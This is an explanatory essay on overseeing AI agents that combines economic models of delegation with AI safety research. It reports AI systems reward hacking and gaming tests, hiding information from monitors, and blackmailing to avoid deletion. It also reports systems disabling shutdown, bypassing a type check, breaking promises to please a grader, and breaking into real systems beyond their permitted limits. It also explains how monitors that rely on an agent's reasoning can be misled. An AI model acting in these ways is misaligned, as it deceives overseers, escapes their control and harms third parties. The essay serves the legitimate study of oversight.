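Managers can also make their early results look better than they should. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a manager who can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by charging loyal customers too much. Investors see only the firm's total earnings, which they use to forecast later earnings. The manager cares about the share price because she may have to sell some shares soon, perhaps in a takeover.

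Suppose a manager expects to sell a tenth of her shares, investors require a 10% return, and an extra dollar of earnings this year raises their forecast for every later year by 20 cents. By Stein's formula, she will keep boosting this year's earnings until the last dollar she adds costs 1.47 dollars next year. The efficient limit is 1.10 dollars. As in Holmstrom's model of effort, investors subtract the boost they expect whether or not she delivers it, so they would undervalue the company if she held back. Unlike the effort in Holmstrom's model, however, the boost destroys value.

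The 20 cents plays the same role as K, the fraction of each surprise by which the shop owner moves her estimate. If it were 40 cents, the manager would give up as much as 1.71 dollars. So when an overseer reacts strongly to each week's result, the agent has a stronger incentive to improve that result by making later ones worse. A shop agent might do this by not reordering stock, which would make week four look better but leave the shelves empty in week six.

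Stein's managers respond to share prices, but the firms in *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring* (von Thadden, 1995) choose short-term investments because they fear that outside investors will end a project early. If investors know less than the firm does, even long-term contracts may not make profitable long-term projects possible. Investors can overcome this short-term bias by monitoring the firm. That is a reason for the shop owner to read the agent's orders and notes as well as its profits, so that she can distinguish money spent on winning customers from money wasted.

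*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) replaces the investors with a board. A new chief executive divides money between a short-term project and a more profitable long-term one, and the board decides after the early results whether to keep her. She favours the short-term project to protect her job. Stock options that she can keep only by staying for years are a common remedy for short-term thinking, but here they strengthen that preference, because dismissal would cost her the options too.

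But even a board that could dictate every decision would usually put some money into the short-term project, because its results come early and reveal the executive's talent. Laux compares this with a university that encourages a new professor to publish a few modest papers before attempting a major work. The shop owner could ask the agent to run a two-week promotion on one product while its larger plan develops. A good result would make it less likely that the agent has low ability, though it would not prove that the larger plan is sound.

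These papers are theoretical, and none is about AI agents. An agent that doesn't know it might be removed can't act to avoid removal. But an owner who replaces every agent losing money in week nine and copies the rest will end up with agents that favour quick returns, even if none of them responded to a threat.

### Failures that nobody stops

Too much patience is also harmful. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why lenders keep funding projects they should never have started. In its model, a good project takes one stage and a poor one takes two. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first stage.

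Suppose a project has two stages that cost 1 million dollars each, and a poor project returns 1.3 million when finished. A bank that funds a poor project from start to finish loses 700,000 dollars. But once the bank has spent the first million, spending the second would return 1.3 million, so it funds the second stage. The bank would like to deter applicants with poor projects by threatening to stop, but they know that stopping would not be in its interest.

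The shop owner's decision also depends on when she first reviews the strategy. The strategy is worth starting only if it has at least a 42% chance of being sound, so she should not start it if the chance is 20%. If it is already running and she reviews it in week four, she should stop it. By week eight, a 14% chance is enough to justify continuing, so if she first reviews it then, she should let it run. An employee could therefore protect a favourite agent by delaying the first review.

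Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the money between two banks can make the threat believable. The first bank has to share the proceeds with the second, so it puts less work into rescuing a poor project. If the expected return then drops to 900,000 dollars, nobody will pay for the second stage, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying. The arrangement also deters slow projects that are highly profitable, because their backers can't count on a second loan. An economy can end up with small banks and quick projects even though large banks and slow, lucrative projects would leave everyone better off.

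A shop owner can make a similar commitment by setting milestones and a maximum loss before the agent starts, and having a colleague enforce them. One sound strategy in five would miss the week-four milestone, and stopping it then would forfeit $4,100 in profit. Keeping a weak agent until week 12 would cost $1,600. Because stopping a sound strategy costs her more than twice as much as keeping a weak agent, waiting can be justified even when success is unlikely.

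### Plans that an overseer would not have chosen

Some good plans look bad even to experts. In 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder. They later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer with the power to reject moves might well have rejected it.

The rules of Go settle who has won, so an odd-looking move that leads to a win is a good move. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that most real tasks lack such a clear measure of success. If an agent earns a high score with a strategy that nobody understands, the strategy may be a real discovery, or it may score well without doing what people wanted. The second case is called reward hacking, and it is hardest to notice when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

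MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that tries to prevent this. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more frequent if high rewards follow them. The two methods give an action different amounts of credit:

ordinary training: immediate reward + all later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's score for how useful an action seems likely to be later on, given without seeing what the action led to. The agent carries out the action whatever the score. Because training doesn't credit an action for later rewards, it gives the agent no reason to set up a trick now that will earn reward several steps later.

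An agent trained with MONA can still learn a strategy that loses money at first and pays off later. A price cut that loses 200 dollars this week will earn a positive total reward if the overseer sees how it could win regular customers and scores it highly enough to outweigh the loss. In this respect, long-term plans fare better under MONA than under a board that looks only at early profits.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same rewards for each.

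| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so easy that bad code passed | Lower scores in training, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two | Pushed in one |

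In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

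MONA does not stop tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. It could also learn to make an action sound better to the overseer than it is. The method does not guarantee good behaviour over many steps either, since an agent may have learned bad behaviour elsewhere.

Training an agent with MONA means giving up unconventional plans. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for such an agent, because the move's merit surprised the people who would have had to approve it. An overseer can recover some of these plans by having better judges, such as a research team or a prediction market, score the actions, or by letting training look a few steps ahead. In the camera task, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the agent more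 likely to block the camera. Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring first.

Basing approval on outcomes brings the original problem back. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the copy's success became the approval score for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy detected it.

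In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval used in the original project with the predictions of a trained model, which is closer to what a real overseer would have. In the original project's data for the camera task, a neural network agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The best version of Heath's agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

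Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so the lack of observed cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The experiment does not show whether a realistic overseer can give good enough approval to train a capable agent without rewarding tricks.

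The owner can use milestones to judge some of the plans that approval excludes, since checking whether a strategy's predictions come true doesn't require understanding the strategy. But a milestone is an outcome, so if a developer also used it as a reward in training, the agent could learn to reach 40% repeat customers by whatever means was easiest. The owner could then no longer use that figure to judge whether the strategy was sound.

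## Telling mistakes from misalignment

Suppose the shop agent reaches its milestone of 40% repeat customers by emailing coupons that take prices below the owner's minimum, and the sales lose 900 dollars. It may have misread her price list, or it may have known she would object and sent the coupons anyway to reach the target. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, misreading the list is a mistake and knowingly ignoring it is misalignment. The accounts show the same loss in both cases, so she can't tell from them which it was.

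The size of a loss doesn't show whether an agent made a mistake or is misaligned, because a misplaced decimal point can lose more money than a deliberate breach, and a deliberate breach can make money. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment. Some researchers use the word for any departure from what a user or developer intended, harmful or not. Others also apply it to behaviour that harms people or society. If harm alone counted as evidence, misalignment could explain every failure, and nobody could test that explanation.

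The owner needs to know the cause because each cause needs a different fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a company that catches its model deleting the code used to monitor the model. If the model was only trying to speed up the software, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. In the shop, a clearer price list would fix the problem only if the agent had misread the old one.

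### Evidence beyond the loss

The agent's reasoning is the easiest place to start. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the shop agent wrote that the coupons broke the owner's rule but that the target mattered more, the owner would have strong evidence of misalignment. If it wrote that the minimum applied only to new customers, she would have some evidence of a mistake. Neither would be conclusive, because models do not always write down what drives their behaviour and can write excuses.

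She can also clarify the instruction and see whether the behaviour stops. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

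Overseers can also vary the difficulty of the task or the amount of supervision. An agent that has misread a price list will make the same mistake whether the owner is in the shop or on holiday. If it breaks the rule only while she is away, it probably knows the rule. If it breaks the rule only when the target is hard to reach, the target is probably part of the reason.

Concealment is often the strongest sign of misalignment, because an agent that doesn't know it has done wrong has nothing to hide. The shop agent might delete the coupon emails or record the sales at full price. The explanation can still be innocent, such as a routine that clears old emails every night, so the owner should check whether the same records disappear in weeks when the agent has followed the rules.

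### What concealment does to the estimate

A hypothetical example shows how strongly concealment can indicate misalignment. Suppose that of 1,000 shop agents that break a pricing rule, 50 are misaligned and 950 made a mistake. The owner's prior for misalignment is then 5%. If concealment appears in 60% of the misaligned cases and 2% of the mistakes, its likelihood ratio is 30.

| | Misaligned | Mistaken | Probability of misalignment |
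|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of concealment | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| No signs of concealment | 20 | 931 | 2% |

Even with such strong evidence, nearly four in ten of the agents that seem to hide something have only made mistakes, because mistakes are so much more common than misalignment. The result also depends heavily on how often mistakes look like concealment. If 10% of them did, perhaps because of careless record-keeping, an agent that seemed to hide something would have only a 24% chance of being misaligned.

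A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 2.1%, which may still be too high. In the earlier example of grave harm, the owner should halt an agent once the probability that it will cause a million-dollar loss exceeds 1%. If half of misaligned agents would cause such a loss, that probability is still just over 1% after the clean result, so she might take away the agent's access to the bank account but keep it in charge of prices.

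A second clean test of equal quality would lower the probability of misalignment to 0.9% if the two tests were independent. They would not be independent if the agent recognised both as tests.

### How an investigation works

Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics or model incrimination, although it may also clear the model. *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted as it did, then change the prompt or the setting and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. They practised on six simulated environments in which agents did something that looked bad but their reasons were unclear. Nobody knows for certain why a model acts, so the investigators accepted an explanation only when independent experiments supported it.

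In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then submit a small file. The library already contained many type errors, such as code that treats text as a number, so the check blocked the submission. The model could fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. It often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

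The investigators first asked whether the workaround was intentional. The model took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the same situation as an outsider, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it would sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The investigators concluded that the model was disposed to avoid work.

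The investigators then tested whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its work. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. A model trying to hide the workaround should therefore have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but the investigators never saw this pattern.

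This clean result is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems. The model may have recognised the test, failed to understand the choice, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong. Suppose that, for such reasons, the test would expose only 10% of misaligned agents instead of 60%. With the same prior of 5%, a clean result would lower the probability of misalignment only to 4.6%. The investigators reported no substantial evidence of misalignment and said that they could easily be wrong.

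*Model Incrimination* also finds that frontier models cheat strategically for reward, while weaker models do not. An overseer should therefore be careful about assuming that a harmless explanation for an old model's behavior also applies to its successor.

The method depends on good records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving the full message history and copies of the files so that investigators can repeat the incident. Repeating it is harder when the agent has interacted with the outside world. The company also needs a monitor with few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work. A shop owner would probably have to ask the developer or a specialist to investigate, but she can at least keep the records.

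### Tests that excuse too much or accuse too much

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study by Hopman and colleagues of models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs when the prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The rate fell to 18% when the researchers removed that instruction.

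The instruction clearly caused much of the blackmail, but it doesn't excuse the model, because nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone and it still did so in 18% of runs without the instruction. That is a very high rate for an overseer deciding whether to halt an agent. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

Critics think that investigators can mistakenly excuse a misaligned model, because with enough changes to the instructions a researcher can make almost any bad behaviour disappear and then blame it on confusion. One dispute concerned a model that seemed to underperform on purpose. Investigators found two changes that stopped the behaviour and attributed it to confusion about what the user wanted. A researcher who had tested the model in many more settings replied with results that confusion did not explain well.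 The investigators defended their method but admitted that they had worded their conclusion too strongly.

The critics' point can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of being misaligned. After the owner clarifies a rule, a confused agent stops 95% of the time, and a misaligned agent stops 70% of the time because it now expects her to check. If the agent stops, the probability of misalignment falls only to 3.7%. If it carries on, the probability rises to 24%. Carrying on after a clarification is therefore much stronger evidence for misalignment than stopping is against it.

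Investigators can also misread the effect of a change. If two causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one makes no difference. A change meant to remove confusion may also make the test look less realistic, or restate a rule the model had not been following.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the opposite criticism, that researchers often claim misalignment without ruling out simpler explanations. Behaviour that looks deceptive may come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play or a learned habit of finishing the task by any means. To show how fragile some measurements are, they rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cutoffs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and a judge still classed 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

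Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different errors. Gupta and colleagues warn about the false alarm rate, which the earlier example put at 2%. The researchers who worry about wrongly excusing models doubt that tests catch as many as 60% of misaligned agents. An overseer should ask for both rates before relying on a test, though often nobody has measured either.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

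The pattern of an agent's errors across many attempts is another possible clue. *The Hot Mess of AI* puts its split between bias and variance into a formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a shop should order 100 sandwiches. One agent orders 130 every time, and another orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half. Each is always wrong by 30, so both have an average squared error of 900. The first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures incoherence as variance divided by total error, which gives 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

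The researchers tested models available in mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The tests predate current models, so the result may not hold for them.

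The shop owner could have the agent work out each order five times and place an order for the average, which would help the second agent but not the first. She could not do this with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

Splitting error into bias and variance does not separate misalignment from mistakes. An agent that misreads the same column of the price list every week makes a consistent error without knowing it, while a deceptive agent can look merely inconsistent. If each task scores 1 when done properly and 0 otherwise, an agent that deliberately sabotages one task in ten has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. Its incoherence is therefore 90%, the same as for an honest agent that makes a mistake on one task in ten.

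An agent that behaves well in every test would have no error to analyse. *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges that its method needs tasks with clear right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. Forensics can sometimes help. If investigators found that the sabotage always happened when the owner was away, errors that had seemed random would prove completely consistent under that condition.

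### Incidents that fit neither label

Under these definitions, an agent either knew it was doing wrong or did not. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which it was hard to tell which was true. They happened during security exercises where Claude models had to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and they broke into real systems unrelated to the exercises.

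In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

If the model believed the systems were not real, its actions were a mistake, and Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A longer investigation changed that view. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. It also admitted possible harm more often, 27% of the time rather than 13%, when researchers described their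 question as a private note that operators would not read.

Anthropic then reran three of the models from points in the original records, after changing the evidence or instructions in front of them.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but took forbidden actions about as often |
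| Claude Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was real | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record of a years-old real business | Engaged with the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | Engaged with it in 23%, mostly just to read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Never engaged with it |
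| Internal research model | A way to end an impossible task without penalty | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7's behaviour is the closest to an ordinary mistake. It said the company was real, but usually thought it had permission to attack the company. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. The research model stopped on its own after recognising a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, so its restraint was partly luck.

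Anthropic describes two faults that fall between the definitions of a mistake and misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 had evidence that its target was real but kept explaining it away. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools that read its internal activity gave only weak evidence that it had unspoken doubts.

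None of the four models tried to conceal what it had done, so an owner who searched for concealment would have cleared them all. Using the earlier numbers, that owner would have put the chance of misalignment at 2% for a model that had just broken into a company's database. The decision to halt such a model depends less on whether it is misaligned than on how likely it is to do the same again.

In the assessment, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when it was reminded of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Overseers should therefore repeat an important limit just before a risky step or, better, have the software enforce it.

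Overseers should also be wary of monitors that rely on an agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if that model had not written about the harm, so it makes sense to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

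Training may have contributed. Anthropic had removed some training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake. A version of the model with more of this training scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released version. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the setting was fake, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real one.

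### Models that learn to please their grader

Training can also produce a model that behaves well only because it expects to be scored. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developer intended, a model that pursues high scores acts the same as one that pursues what the developer intended. A good record under such a grader therefore doesn't help an overseer tell which kind of model they have.

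*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell mistakes from misalignment. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one behaviour and developers who wanted another. The other copy's documents swapped the two behaviours. If each copy then did what its documents said the grader rewarded, the model was trying to satisfy the grader rather than the developers. The researchers conveyed this information through training rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

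The researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders, then tested the method on all three. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

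| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one if it thinks the grader wants honesty, but far less honest if it thinks the grader wants the opposite. An overseer who saw only the 9% could easily conclude that training had improved the model's values. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. For coding style, the grader's influence also grew on average across 14 tests, though the increase was unclear in some of them. The released o3 had further training, so these figures do not describe it.

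Breaking a promise to please a grader counts as misalignment if the model knows that its developers want honesty. In one example, the late version recalled that the company's leaders treated a broken promise as a serious failure, but broke its promise anyway because its answers were usually scored on whether the tests passed. The model needed no long-term plan or hostility to do this. A shop agent with the same tendency might keep honest books as long as it thought the owner checked them, but falsify them if it thought she looked only at profit.

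Researchers disagree about how far this tendency spreads. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained to cheat for reward also cheated in some other settings, but showed almost no other misalignment. Anthropic found worse effects in a version of Claude Opus 4.8 it trained in settings that encourage cheating. That version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs of one test, while none of the production models did. Because the two results come from different models and tests, an overseer who learns that an agent games its targets should investigate, but shouldn't assume that the agent would also steal.

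### Safety that comes from weakness

An agent with bad values may still be safe if it cannot do much harm. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic warns that misalignment could cause more extreme harm as AI systems become more capable.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shop agent is misaligned and would empty the bank account if it could, but only a 4% chance that such an agent would succeed. The probability of the loss is then 0.2%, well below the 1% at which the owner should halt the agent. If a newer model were equally likely to be misaligned but would succeed 40% of the time, the probability would be 2%, and she should not give it the same access.

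Weakness also makes test results easier to trust, because a less capable agent is less likely to recognise a test or conceal misbehaviour well. Both advantages shrink as models improve. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and earn more, so its trading results could look reassuring just as the risk from misalignment rises. The owner should therefore reassess the risk before each upgrade, and should not count the old model's harmless record as evidence that the new one has good values.

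## How much authority to give when ability and values are both uncertain

An owner who doubts her agent's values has more options than halting it or leaving it in full control. She could let it recommend prices, let it set prices and place small orders, or give it the bank account as well. The table uses invented figures for the next 50 weeks. It assumes that a well-meaning agent earns the gain shown and that a misaligned one causes the largest loss its powers allow.

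| Authority | Gain, in dollars | Largest loss | Expected result at a 2% chance of misalignment | Expected result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend prices | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 950 |
| Set prices and order up to 500 dollars of stock | 3,000 | 500 | 2,930 | 2,825 |
| The same, plus the bank account | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3,900 | 2,250 |

At a probability of 2%, she does best to grant all three powers. Above 4%, she should take away the bank account but leave the agent in charge of prices, because halting it would cost her almost 3,000 dollars. A lower estimate of the agent's ability, by contrast, reduces the gain in every row. If all the gains become negative, limiting the agent's powers won't make it worth keeping.

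### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues base the decision to delegate on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, and value alignment is how closely its aims match those of the person delegating. Reach is the set of options open to it, which changes from row to row in the table.

In their example of reach, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and the same aims. Each is given a random box and opens it unless its contents are negative on average. Alice has access to three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and the third is negative, so she leaves it shut and averages 0.67 a box. Bob has access to the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob act for her, and would gain even if he charged her 1 a box.

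Reach can also make a bad agent more harmful. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent trying to harm Alice would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than the best one she has without it. But an agent may also have access to much worse options than she does. A bank account mostly adds options of this harmful kind, since it lets a good shop agent earn only a little more but could let a bad one lose a great deal more.

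### Trusting an agent with every decision

Let S be the option the agent would choose, O any option the owner could choose herself, and E her expectation. She can trust the agent with every decision only if, for every option in every possible decision:

E(S) ≥ E(O)

If the overseer and the agent share the same values, this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. Total trust requires that whenever the overseer learns that the agent expects a plan to earn at least some amount, she then expects at least that amount too.

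If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Let u be the owner's measure of value and V the agent's. Suppose she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. For any two actions a and b, it must then be true that:

if E(u(a)) > E(u(b)) for the owner, then E(V(a)) > E(V(b)) for the agent

The condition requires the agent to prefer whatever the overseer would prefer if she knew its beliefs and aims. A single disagreement breaks the condition, because it covers every decision, including a choice between just the two actions they rank differently. The proof needs a wide enough range of possible decisions, which a general-purpose agent is likely to face.

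Trusting an agent with one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states of the world, which could be a hot week and a cold week at the shop. The owner can stock ice cream or soup. The right choice earns 100 dollars and the wrong one loses 100, so without a forecast her expected profit is zero either way. The agent has a better forecast, which gives heat an 80% chance in a hot week and cold a 90% chance in a cold week.

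| Actual week | Agent expects from ice cream | Agent expects from soup | Agent's choice | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 60 | −60 | Ice cream | 100 |
| Cold | −80 | 80 | Soup | 100 |

Delegating is therefore worth 100 dollars a week to her, although the agent is never certain of the weather.

The original example leaves out misalignment. Suppose the agent is biased towards ice cream and values each order of it at 100 dollars more than it is worth to the owner. In a cold week, the agent values ice cream at 20 dollars and soup at 80, so it still orders soup, and the owner loses nothing by delegating. But if the choice were between soup that earns a certain 50 dollars and ice cream that earns nothing, the agent would order the ice cream and cost her 50 dollars. She can trust it with decisions that depend on the weather, where its forecast matters more than its bias, and should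 make the others herself.

After a poor start, she should therefore look at which kinds of decisions lost money. If the losses came from one supplier's goods, she could take back control of those orders and leave the rest to the agent. But each kind of decision has fewer results than the whole shop, so its record is noisier.

She also has to make sure the limit works in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) recalls the distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal and real authority. The owner may keep the formal right to approve every order, but if the agent chooses which options to show her and how to compare them, it has much of the real authority.

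### Limiting the share of cases an agent can influence

An owner can also limit how many cases an agent affects. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang work out how strict this limit should be when an AI only gives advice and may be lying.

A medical treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%, and the system's designer doesn't know which patients it works for. Treating a patient it works for is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth -1, and not treating is worth 0. Without more information, the designer treats nobody. The designer can instead give the AI new information about each patient that divides them into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, and ask the AI how that information relates to the need for treatment.

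In both the best and worst cases, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI reports this, and the designer treats them and gets 0.4 per patient on average. In the worst case, the AI lies, reporting that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. The lie fits everything the designer knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6 per patient on average.

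This lie is impossible if the new information singles out less than 20% of patients. To get the larger group treated, the AI must claim that at least half of it needs treatment. But that group is more than 80% of patients, so the claim would imply that more than 40% of all patients need treatment, which is above the known rate of 40%. The AI can then affect only the patients singled out.

| Policy | Share singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best policy if the chance of misalignment is |
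|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The last column is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance that the AI is misaligned, trust is worth 0.4 − p and the hedge is worth 0.2 − 0.4p. They are worth the same when p is one third, and the hedge is worth nothing when p is one half.

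Poor early results could move an overseer down the table one row at a time. If the chance of misalignment starts at 25%, evidence twice as likely from a misaligned AI as from an aligned one raises it to 40%, and the overseer should then use the hedge. A second piece of evidence just as strong raises it to 57%, and the overseer should then ignore the AI.

The hedge is the best policy only when the known data are fairly uninformative. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the AI can't get the wrong group treated in this way. A designer who cares only about the average result should then trust the AI fully if the chance of misalignment is at most 50%, and ignore it otherwise. A designer who can't tolerate mistreating more than one patient in ten could still single out only 10%.

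The misaligned AI in this model knows the truth and wants the worst possible result, so the model overstates the danger from an agent with a slight bias towards ice cream. The way this AI lies is still a realistic worry. For example, a shop agent that advises on refund claims could approve the usual 40% every month and still pay the wrong customers. The owner would have to check individual claims, because totals that match her books are weak evidence of honesty.

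### When an agent gains by letting itself be stopped

Limits on an agent do little if it can get around them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

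Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive. The agent's gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is:

average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

This is never negative, because the person stops only the actions the agent would itself want stopped. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

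For example, suppose the shop agent is considering a promotion. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner would gain 100 dollars and a 30% chance that she would lose 150, perhaps because she dislikes the damage to the shop's image. Running the promotion without asking her is worth 25 dollars on average, while waiting for her decision is worth 70, because she would approve the promotion only if she stood to gain.

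Her mistakes reduce that gain. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 70 − 115e, which beats acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 39% of the time. A more confident agent that puts the chance of success at 95% should wait only if she is wrong less than about 7% of the time, and an agent that is certain of success has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake.

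Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more often the person approves as the action's true value rises. The second term is what the agent would lose if it were overruled at random. Waiting benefits the agent when it is unsure and the person's decisions carry information. An example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

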